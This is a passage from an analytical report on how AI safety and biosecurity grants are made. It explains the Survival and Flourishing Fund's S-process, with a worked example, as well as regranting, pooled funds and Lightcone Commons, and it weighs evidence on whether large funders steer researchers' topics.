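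A change of officer doesn't always hurt a grantee. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, instead of Yassif, investigated the Johns Hopkins center's next large grant from Open Philanthropy, which was bigger than the first at $20.2 million over three years. The center was well known and had many supporters by then. A new organization that only one officer understands would be in a weaker position.

Program officers sometimes continue their work at other funds. In August 2026 EA Funds, a group of charitable funds linked to effective altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025. The outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Several of them plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and another fund, so some applicants will deal with the same people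 as before. The Long-Term Future Fund's replacement has one full-time employee.

Michael Belinsky's move has attracted more attention because of its timing. He directed Schmidt Sciences' AI institute and led its AI safety program until he left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. The program's first two calls for proposals had closed by then, and the decisions on them are now late. The third call closed after he left, and its decisions weren't due until the autumn. Manifund reports the departure and the missed dates without linking them, and the timing alone doesn't show that his departure caused the delays. A large number of proposals or slow university contracts could equally have delayed the awards, and the staff may have been behind schedule before he resigned. Job advertisements for his old institute still refer to an unnamed director.

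## Dividing the decision among many evaluators

A funder that doesn't want to depend on one program officer's judgment can ask several people to evaluate the same applications, but it then needs a rule for combining their answers. Averaging their scores favors projects that everyone finds acceptable, while giving each evaluator a separate budget may lead two of them to fund the same need and leave others unmet. The S-process tries to avoid both problems. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, whose "S" stands for "simulation", according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Critch sits on the board of the company that runs it, Tallinn pays for many of the grants, and Habryka has since launched a competitor.

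### The S-process step by step

The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, each draw a curve for every applicant instead of proposing a grant size. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received, and it can't rise as funding increases. An evaluator might think that the first $100,000 would save a good project and that the fifth $100,000 would pay for a nicer office. The donor draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much the donor values letting that person direct another dollar.

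A program then hands out a simulated budget in small steps. In a simplified version, $v_{ij}(x)$ is the value evaluator $i$ puts on the next dollar to applicant $j$, who already has $x$. The donor's value for the next dollar through evaluator $i$, who has already directed $y$, is $w_i(y)$. Each step makes two choices:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, w_i(y_i), \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \, v_{i^*j}(x_j)$$

The program assigns each dollar to the evaluator with the highest remaining value on the donor's curves, then to the applicant with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves. It updates the totals and repeats until the budget runs out. Since $x_j$ includes money from every evaluator, no evaluator funds a need that another has already met.

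Here is an invented example with two evaluators, Ana and Ben, and three applicants. The numbers show how much good each evaluator expects from each successive $100,000.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana: policy institute | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana: training course | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: laboratory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
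| Ben: policy institute | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben: training course | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The donor has $600,000 and trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns.

| Turn | Evaluator | Recipient of $100,000 | Value | Evaluator's next-best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory | 10 | Policy institute, 7 |
| 2 | Ben | Policy institute | 9 | Training course, 8 |
| 3 | Ana | Laboratory | 8 | Policy institute, 5 |
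| 4 | Ben | Training course | 8 | Policy institute, 7 |
| 5 | Ana | Laboratory | 6 | Policy institute, 5 |
| 6 | Ben | Policy institute | 7 | Training course, 6 |

The laboratory gets $300,000, the institute $200,000 and the course $100,000. Ana would have put $100,000 into the institute before giving the laboratory its third $100,000, but Ben had already covered the institute's most urgent need.

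Ben thinks the laboratory is worthless, but it still gets the largest grant because his rating of zero affects only his own share of the money. The laboratory would get less under other rules. If the donor averaged the two sets of numbers, the institute would get $300,000, the laboratory $200,000 and the course $100,000. If the donor counted only the lower of the two numbers for each project, so that both evaluators had to agree, the laboratory would get nothing.

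The donor can also trust one evaluator more than the other. If the donor's curves gave Ben four turns and Ana two, each applicant would get $200,000.

In the actual process, evaluators meet several times. They use approval voting to choose which disagreements to discuss, and they can change their curves until the end of the last meeting, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donors then make final adjustments. The fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process was designed to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Some evaluators publicly disendorsed grants in that round, but they couldn't block money that a colleague had directed to those projects.

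Projects that many people like moderately have a second route to funding. The program averages all the evaluators' curves, giving each person equal influence, and treats the result as one more evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender". In 2025 this average accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total.

An evaluator can gain by understating how much they value a grant. Suppose Ben enters 5 and 4.5 for the institute's first two grants instead of 9 and 7. He then spends his first two turns on the course. Ana sees that nobody has funded the institute and gives it $100,000 on her third turn, and Ben adds the second $100,000 on his. The institute gets the same amount as before, the course gets $100,000 more, and the laboratory gets $100,000 less. Colleagues who discuss their curves may notice this, and a donor who suspects Ben of understating can trust him less next time. But the temptation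 exists in any system that lets one person rely on another's spending.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results suggest how often a grant depends on a few enthusiasts. The fund divided its evaluators into a Main Track of six people and two specialized tracks of three people each, one concerned with freedom and one with fairness. All three tracks could fund any eligible application. Of the 88 grants the fund listed, 30 got all their money from a single track. These were mostly small and totaled about $4.5 million. Some large grants came almost entirely from one track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, was due $1,607,000, of which the Freedom Track supplied $1,561,000 and the Main Track the remaining $46,000.

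These figures are only a rough guide to disagreement, because evaluators in a track that gave nothing may have liked the project but seen that someone else had already funded it, as Ana did with the institute.

### Regrantors and speculation grants

Each regrantor decides alone, so regranting needs no rule for combining opinions. Manifund, which gives some individuals budgets to regrant, made 144 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $42,000.

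The Survival and Flourishing Fund has about 40 regrantors of its own, whom it calls Speculators. Most have a budget of around $400,000 to $500,000, and Speculators can approve a grant within a week of an application. Each budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how far the fund intends to follow that person's advice. If the next full round recommends a larger grant to the same project, the fund pays the difference. If the round recommends a smaller one, the project keeps what it has already been paid.

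The next round also determines how much each Speculator can give in future. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of a Speculator with $200,000 who approves a $50,000 grant. The round's evaluators judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use of money in the round. Tallinn decides how generously to refill the budgets, and in the example he pays three times the assessed value, so the Speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000. If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, the budget would have stayed at $150,000.

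This is a clever way to reward good judgment, but it rewards agreement with later evaluators more than it rewards results. A project may be only a few months old when the evaluators assess it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it doesn't generally track what grantees do after a grant, so the refill can't depend much on what they achieved. A Speculator who finds a project the evaluators don't appreciate loses influence, even if the project succeeds years later.

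Speculators also control entry to the main round, since only a speculation grant guarantees that the evaluators will consider an application. Evaluators can choose to consider an application without one, but they rarely do. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. That figure leaves out the applicants whom Speculators turned down, so it doesn't show an applicant's chance of reaching the main round.

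### Two hundred proposals in thirty hours

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has been an evaluator three times. In 2021 he struggled to find enough applications worth funding, but there were plenty by 2024 and more in 2025. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that in both 2024 and 2025 he spent well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

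One of his rules was to give low priority to training programs and other indirect work, partly because he expected other people to fund it. That is sensible as long as someone else does. When a dozen people make such guesses privately, a whole category could go unfunded, which is one reason the meetings matter.

The workload grew again in 2026, when evaluators faced about 200 proposals, up from 120 the year before. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the six Main Track evaluators, the fund told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. It asked them to skim all the proposals in one hour, or about 18 seconds each, and to form an opinion on at least 50. Even without skimming or meetings, 30 hours would have allowed 36 minutes for each of those 50. The critic spent much longer than 30 hours but still read no application in full, and reports that evaluators often used AI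 summaries.

Twelve evaluators working 30 hours each would have directed about $175,000 per hour in 2026, compared with roughly $13,000 for Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. If the evaluators averaged 100 hours, the figure would still be about $53,000. This comparison overstates the gap a little because it leaves out the Speculators' work, while a Coefficient grantmaker's hours include staff meetings and looking for applicants. But the gap is so large that an S-process evaluator must usually be judging on reputation, a summary and a quick conversation.

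Specifying the curves also takes skill. According to the critique, one experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the critic objected. Another participant, who may have been that evaluator, replied that the numbers made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the critique. The critic also thought that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values. If so, the program calculated precise grants using settings that did not reflect anyone's opinion.

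A reply on the fund's behalf disputed some of the details. The edit log showed only four cases in which the software had reverted or cut short the critic's notes, and the worst bug had affected three proposals for less than a day. The fund also defended its long application form, saying a shorter one would attract careless applications that competed for the evaluators' attention. The tradeoff is real, but a long form also filters out busy people.

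The critic still thought the fund did much more good than harm and guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better process could have achieved with the same money.

Mowshowitz also warns donors not to think only about what the next dollar will do, which is what evaluators estimate in the S-process. If two equally good organizations apply, one might pay for its best project first and request money to add a minor one, while the other spends freely elsewhere and then announces that its best project will close without a grant. An honest evaluator would draw a curve that starts higher and is steeper for the second organization, which would then get more money because it planned badly. Evaluators can correct for this only if they know an organization's finances well, and 36 minutes is not long enough to learn them.

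### The 2026 round

The fund invited applications for its main 2026 round until April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30. By mid-October the list contained 115 grants to 114 organizations. The table compares each track's results with the fund's estimates and with the previous year.

| Track | Evaluators | 2026 estimate, $m | 2026 result, $m | 2025 result, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
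| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 | 14.97 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 | 13.99 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | – | 10.40 | 3.58 |
| **Total** | **12** | **14–28** | **63.13** | **34.33** |

Moskovitz's money explains part of the excess, because the fund's announcement had named only Tallinn as a donor. But Tallinn's $34.10 million alone exceeded the top estimate for the whole round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every main round from the second half of 2022 to 2024 also exceeded its estimate, although the total for one of them included $9.62 million from a separate program. Applicants can probably treat the top estimate as a cautious forecast, but a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is of little use to an organization deciding whether to hire in May.

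The three Freedom Track evaluators directed about half the money, an average of $10.4 million each, while the six Main Track evaluators averaged $2.2 million. Shapira (2026), a Main Track evaluator who encouraged people to apply, had expected each of the twelve to direct $3 million to $4 million. The donors' trust in particular evaluators presumably accounts for much of the difference, since the donors' curves determine how much each person directs.

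A track's name describes its evaluators better than it describes the grants, so half the money did not necessarily go to projects about freedom. In 2025, the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. Another $10.71 million went to applications aimed at both freedom and fairness, and $18.91 million went to applications aimed at neither.

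The fund also opened three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each had $2 million to $4 million and separate evaluators. The fund expected to announce those results by the end of November.

Survival and Flourishing Corp, which handles the practical side of the grants, publicly acknowledged problems with the round. In an update on September 9, quoted by Manifund, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also admitted that the company had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. The company says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would predictably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

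Part of the confusion concerned a new advisory panel of nine outside organizations. The company asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and risks were in dispute, and to give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. Evaluators and Speculators first heard that the panel could approve or veto grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the panel never had that power, and Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake. The company itself decides after reading the panel's opinions. It tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but not who gave which.

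Four members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but the Center for Human-Compatible AI appeared on the fund's 2025 list of grants. The company wanted these organizations' advice because they know the field well. But they may also compete with the applicants for money and staff, and a rejected applicant can't answer criticism from an anonymous reviewer. Publishing a summary of the objections would help applicants respond and keep the reviewers anonymous.

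The critic quoted above also complained that the rules the fund introduced during the round to avoid giving too much to "advocacy" projects were confusing and wasted evaluators' time. The participant who endorsed the critique wrote that the fund had suggested they wait to write publicly about their main concern until the fund settled its policy in September.

In 2025 the fund recommended $258,000 for research by John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, with support from both the Main and Freedom tracks. It withdrew the recommendation on October 3, three days after announcing the results, saying it had learned of public statements by him that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Manifund does not identify the statements. Wentworth had already received a speculation grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended sum.

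In both cases the evaluators' curves had produced a grant and someone else stopped it. A donor should be able to refuse to pay, and a company should be able to decline work that it thinks will do harm. However, this means that an enthusiastic evaluator is not enough for an applicant to the S-process, who must also be acceptable to the donors and the company. In 2026 the evaluators didn't fully understand how the company would decide.

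### Pooled funds and Lightcone Commons

In a pooled fund, donors give their money to a small team that chooses the grants. This suits people who can't spend weeks studying grants, and it lets a field draw on thousands of small gifts. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way. When it closed, it planned to spend its remaining money, about $2.8 million, on existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give $4 million in 2026 under Lowe Lundin, who is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.

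Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. More than 2,000 people contributed a combined $1.5 million to it in 2025. Small donors therefore have fewer ways to give to professionally managed funds, just as large donors are giving far more. Small donors' money adds little to the total, but a single donor can't easily pressure a fund that has thousands of donors.

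Lightcone Commons, Habryka's version of the S-process, requires less time from applicants and evaluators and aims to run a round every month. It also lets invited "direct grantors" make immediate grants on their own. The next round repays them from the first money it allocates to the same project. This resembles speculation grants, except that repayment depends on how much the round gives that project rather than on a general score for good judgment.

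Habryka had tried to speed up the process before. In 2023, applicants to Lightspeed Grants could ask for an answer in less than 60 days, and evaluators could fund those applicants before the round ended, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

Applications for the first Lightcone Commons round closed on August 23, and recommendations were due about two months later. By November 1 the site had not published a list of grants, but some applicants apparently knew their results. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, said it would receive $275,000. The organizers expected the round to distribute about $45 million, two or three times their first estimate.

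Donors to Lightcone Commons pay a fee of up to 5 percent on top of their grants, and evaluators get two-fifths of it. If every donor in a $45 million round paid the full rate, fifteen evaluators would share $900,000, or $60,000 each. The true figure is lower because large donors pay a lower rate and the Long-Term Future Fund paid no fee. Still, the pay is high enough for evaluators to spend more than 30 hours on the job.

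| Method | Who chooses | Time to a decision | Cost | Who can block a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund round | Evaluators, with influence set by the donors | Just over five months in 2026 | At least 30 hours per evaluator, plus a long application | Donors, and the company that handles the grants |
| Speculation grant | One Speculator | One week at best; usually a few weeks to a month | The same long application | The fund, because Speculators only advise it |
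| Pooled fund | A small team of managers | Depends heavily on staffing | Managers' time | The managers, and the charity that hosts the fund |
| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators, with influence set by the donors | About two months planned for the first round | Up to 5 percent of the grants | Donors |

Coefficient's program officers usually take one to three months to decide, so dividing a decision among many people doesn't have to make it much slower. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is slow mainly because it runs one main round a year and collects every application before it starts.

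### Whether more evaluators bring more diversity

Several evaluators are more likely than one to spot an unusual but excellent project, provided they don't all think alike. Suppose each of twelve people has a 10 percent chance of seeing such a project's value. If they judge independently, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of them will want to fund it. If they form four independent groups of three, and the members of each group always agree, the chance falls to 34 percent. If all twelve always agree, it is 10 percent, the same as for a single program officer.

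The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each person has a 10 percent chance of badly overrating a harmful project, a group of twelve independent evaluators is much more likely than a single evaluator to include someone who wants to fund it. A system built around individual evaluators' enthusiasm therefore finds more good outsiders and more bad ones. This is the best argument for letting donors or an administrator refuse a grant at the end, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund did so clumsily in 2026.

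Influence over the fund is also more concentrated than the number of evaluators suggests. If the members of each track had equal influence in 2026, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender's money is credited equally to all twelve evaluators, the Herfindahl index is 0.12. That is equivalent to about eight people with equal influence, or fewer if the donors favored some members of a track over others.

It is harder to tell how independently those people think. Tallinn or one of his fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. Donors agree on the evaluators for each round, and Ashkie posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety already know one another, to ask for suggestions for 2026. Five of the nine evaluators who agreed to be named in 2025 also appear on the fund's public list of Speculators. Five of the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons are on that list too: Eliezer Yudkowsky,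 Nate Soares, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Mowshowitz and Habryka himself.

The applicants overlap as well. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so applicants don't have to fill in another form. But an idea that never reached those funders won't reach Lightcone Commons this way either, and a weak proposal gets another chance with evaluators who may know the first group. Tallinn and Moskovitz also give to both S-process funds.

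About 86 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The twelve evaluators didn't produce much variety among causes, but Tallinn had asked them to concentrate on AI. Adding evaluators can't broaden a fund beyond what its donors want to pay for. The fund's separate rounds for climate change and animal welfare are more likely to broaden it, because the fund sets aside money for those subjects and appoints people who know them.

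Within AI, the tracks do seem to have widened the range of grants. In 2025, three grants depended entirely on the Fairness Track: those to the AI & Democracy Foundation, a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University and a collaboration with a research center at Berkeley. Seventeen depended entirely on the Freedom Track. Some of these would presumably have been funded in a round without specialized tracks, but probably not all of them. The donors still decide how much this variety matters. They let the Fairness Track direct 5 percent of the money in 2025, below the bottom of its estimate, and 13 percent in 2026.

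Matching pledges may do more to diversify an applicant's income. Under this program, applicants receive part of a grant only if other donors contribute, and those who accept this condition get a better score. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, about 28 percent. Most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's grant was a matching pledge. A pledge changed little if the outside money came from people who would have given anyway, but new donors would give an organization more than one source of support.

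The fund also publishes where more money would go, to help other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes how the fund reran the simulation with an extra $5 million after the 2025 round. Donors who follow such a list add money but rely on the opinions of the same twelve evaluators.

The fund could test the claim about diversity with data it already has, the evaluators' curves from before and after their discussions. If the early curves closely agree, the evaluators weren't very different. If the curves agree only afterwards, the consensus formed during the discussions, which could mean that people learned from one another or deferred to the most confident person. Neither S-process fund appears to have published such an analysis, even with the names removed.

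## Whether funders change what researchers work on

Critics often say that big donors steer research. That complaint combines four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Money moves researchers from one topic to another.
2. It moves them away from other valuable work, and nobody takes their place.
3. One funder's opinion decides where they go.
4. That opinion is wrong, or too narrow.

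If a donor pays chemists to move from cosmetics to vaccines, the donor has changed what they work on, but few people would object. A critic needs to establish all four claims, or at least give a reason to worry about a few people setting priorities even when their judgment is good.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence that funding changes what researchers work on comes from medicine. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. But the NIH also publishes calls for research on narrow topics, such as pediatric brain tumors, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how far scientists would move from their earlier work to get that money.

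He measured how closely each scientist's past research resembled the aims of each call, and recorded who applied. His model gives the probability that scientist $i$ applies to call $j$:

$$\Pr(\text{apply}_{ij}) = \alpha + \sigma S_{ij} + \phi P_j + \delta n_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the similarity between the scientist's work and the call, $P$ is the money on offer, and $n$ is the number of competitors the scientist should expect. Myers had to estimate $n$ first, because a large sum also attracts competitors, which deters some scientists. Without this step, scientists would appear much less interested in money than they are.

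The ratio $\phi P / \sigma S$ measures how much similarity a scientist will give up for more money. Myers calls this the elasticity of science and estimates it at about 0.1, so the money on offer has to rise by about 10 percent to make up for a 1 percent loss of similarity.

Getting scientists to change direction is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30 percent, a shift that is common in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a smaller change would require an extra $1 million a year, which meant quadrupling the funds. Most scientists who respond to a call for proposals therefore already work close to its topic. According to the American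 Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to the topic raises a scientist's chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile does.

Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed what people did. NIH reviewers score applications by scientific subject, but applications compete for money within disease institutes, so two equally good proposals can have different chances because one institute has less to spend. Winners published more than comparable losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. It is less clear how long these effects lasted. In 2019 Myers wrote that both faded after four to five years, but in the slides for a 2024 lecture, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, the answer to whether the changes persist is simply "yes". The published paper came out between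 the two, so the later answer may reflect better analysis, but anyone who cites Myers on permanent change should know about the earlier one.

At these prices, most academic grants in AI safety are too small to redirect an established professor. The Waterloo team's $412,500 over two years probably paid for work that its leaders already found interesting. But a program officer who approaches a researcher privately should be able to redirect them for less than the NIH can, because the researcher can be fairly sure of the money, whereas an applicant to a public call may spend weeks on a proposal and get nothing.

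Nobody appears to have repeated Myers's test with philanthropic grants. The closest peer-reviewed work in biology is *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, in which specialists identified issues likely to matter in their field. They expected philanthropy to shape research agendas, partly by supporting unusual approaches that governments don't fund, and warned that large investments in a few groups could reduce diversity. The scan reports informed opinions and doesn't measure how many researchers changed topic.

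### Newcomers are cheaper to influence

Myers studied established biomedical scientists, and he attributes the high cost of redirecting their research to the long, specialized training their field now requires. A new doctoral student has hardly any earlier work to abandon, and AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than researchers who run mouse laboratories.

Most AI safety researchers are new to the field. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, or from about 35 papers to about 1,290, so most of the field's authors must have entered it between those years.

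A funder can have a large effect on what a fast-growing field works on without persuading anyone to switch topics. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, grows by 25 percent a year and loses nobody. After four years it has 244 researchers, 144 of them new. If one funder chose the topics of all the newcomers, it would have decided what 59 percent of the field works on, but a study that followed only the original 100 would find no effect.

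Open Philanthropy set out to influence who entered biosecurity. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), the program officer Claire Zabel described paying for graduate study and internships, partly to help people who were "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity" enter the field and do so sooner. Foundations ordinarily do this when they want more people to work on a problem. As a result, after ten years, the experts the foundation consults will include people it selected for agreeing with it.

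The same approach is now common in AI safety. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant intended solely to help scientists change their laboratory's focus. Coefficient's career-transition grants, which BlueDot Impact now runs, come close because they pay people to move into AI safety. BlueDot could make about 550 average-sized grants with the $4 million that might shift one established biomedical scientist's research by 30 percent. Grants that small can't support anyone for long, but they may determine what a 23-year-old tries first.

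MATS, a training program that Coefficient supports, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Most of them presumably applied because they already wanted to work in the field. Measuring the program's effect would require comparing alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

### Biosecurity: new money and a small pool of experts

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, argued in a 2019 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Open Philanthropy's money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and focusing it on a narrow and extremely unlikely part of the problem. She also thought the change might be irreversible.

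There is little evidence that funders have changed what researchers work on. One account comes from the person who started an EA Forum discussion of the article *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* After talking to several people in the field, this person said that Open Philanthropy's grants had led some established researchers to work on global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs). The researchers were pleased to have a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which work was easiest to fund. They considered GCBRs a valid concern but didn't want them to overwhelm the rest of the field. The account is secondhand, and it withholds names and details so that people would feel free to talk. It also doesn't give the number of conversations it is based on.

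Supporters reply that Open Philanthropy can't have displaced many other donors, because hardly any were interested. Its early survey of the field found that the US government had spent nearly $6 billion on biosecurity in 2012, and described philanthropic involvement as "quite limited". Sloan had left the field by then.

This reply is about money and doesn't address Lentzos's worry, which was about researchers changing topics. When an arms control scholar stops studying government weapons programs to work on engineered pandemics, fewer people are left studying those programs, whether or not a donor had funded the earlier work.

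With its 2017 grant, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security planned to spend about a third of its staff time and its $8 million annual budget on global catastrophic risks. The remaining budget, about $5.3 million, was as much as its whole budget before the grant, so the center could have added the new work without spending less on anything else.

Staff time is harder to add. If the center hired good people to do the extra work, it didn't have to cut anything else. If only its existing senior scholars could do the work, they had to take up to a third of their time from other subjects, or from the government contracts that the grant was meant to replace. A sudden grant therefore displaces the most work in its first years, before anyone has trained new experts. The early-career funding that spread the funder's outlook also eased this shortage of experts.

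Open Philanthropy's grants were also broader than the complaint suggests. Its next large grant to the same center covered biosecurity in general and other work related to the center's mission, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019). Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for outbreaks. It later gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an established Washington nonprofit, $1.9 million to expand its work on GCBRs. NTI announced that grant together with the arrival of Jaime Yassif, who had been Open Philanthropy's program officer for biosecurity. An applicant who disagreed with Yassif's priorities might therefore have had to deal with her again at one of the field's main policy groups.

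One participant in the forum discussion, a professional adviser to philanthropists, found Lentzos's argument inconsistent. The participant suggested that if these researchers are so able, they may have changed topic because Open Philanthropy's reasoning convinced them. Some probably did, but Open Philanthropy offered its reasoning and its money together, so the researchers' decisions can't show which persuaded them.

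Another participant suggested surveying leading biosecurity experts about how the money had changed their field and whether they welcomed it. Such a survey would still be worth doing. A researcher could also compare publications from funded and unfunded centers before and after 2017, which would not depend on what people are willing to say about a funder.

How much a single funder influences biosecurity experts depends on where they work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supplied most of the philanthropic money for work on global catastrophic biological risks in 2024, but the US government spends hundreds of times as much on biosecurity. Someone who wants to write independent policy reports about engineered pandemics has to consider Coefficient's priorities, while a virologist or an army epidemiologist can ignore them.

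### AI safety and research on present harms

In AI, the dispute is between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Many ethics researchers think that work on extreme risks takes attention, talent and money from problems that already hurt people, especially people with little power. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar point, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

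*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. They can, but a funder with only one grant to give still has to choose between them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into steps a critic would have to establish. Hype and investment in AI have risen, but it is not obvious that talk of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did increase investment, the critic would still have to show that more investment draws effort away from present harms.

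Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the argument in an experiment that gave people accounts of existential risk from AI. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). This is good evidence that an individual reader can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but it is not much evidence about a foundation's board or a student choosing a supervisor.

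Silva's counts are more direct evidence about research. Safety's share of papers rose more than tenfold, while ethics' share stayed between about 5 and 7 percent. The total number of papers almost tripled over the same period, from 6,946 to 20,160, so the number of ethics papers at least doubled. If safety research had displaced ethics research on a large scale, ethics' share should have fallen.

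That doesn't rule out displacement, because without the money for safety, ethics research might have grown faster and its share might have doubled. The counts also depend on Silva's definitions, which the language models used to put each paper in a single category, and they don't show who paid for any of the papers.

Silva is mainly concerned with what the growing field leaves out. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. These figures suggest that a safety researcher hired to replace a retiring ethics researcher at a university would be unlikely to continue the old work. They don't measure how often universities make such replacements.

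Roytburg and Miller's data could help show whether researchers moved from ethics to safety. They examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, but that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both. Some of these authors may have moved from ethics to safety, so the split in collaborations doesn't rule out displacement, even though two separate groups are less obviously competing for the same jobs. Others may have gone the other way or always done both. Putting each author's papers in date order would show how many moved in each direction. Matching those dates to grants would directly test the steering argument, but nobody seems to have done this.

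The donors also probably would not have given much of this money to AI ethics otherwise. For Moskovitz and Tuna, the obvious alternatives to an AI safety grant are grants for biosecurity, malaria or farm animal welfare. The money is more likely to displace work on present harms by drawing students away from it. A computer science graduate who cares about the effects of AI can find many paid fellowships in safety, and may never look for one in ethics.

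Silva suggests that AI companies also steer the field through their safety policies. These policies mostly concern biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and few include any threshold for discrimination. They influence which tests researchers build, and the tests influence which research is easy to fund and publish. If this is right, a more varied set of donors would only partly correct the field's direction.

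### How one funder's portfolio changed

AI safety researchers make a similar complaint, that a single funder's enthusiasms decide which methods get money. In late 2024, a LessWrong contributor posted *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* after spending a few hours with Open Philanthropy's grant database. The database listed $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year. About 68 percent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave.

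| Technical AI safety grants, excluding evaluations | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The contributor worried that this would help people thoroughly understand how dangerous AI systems emerge, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them or make anyone act once they existed.

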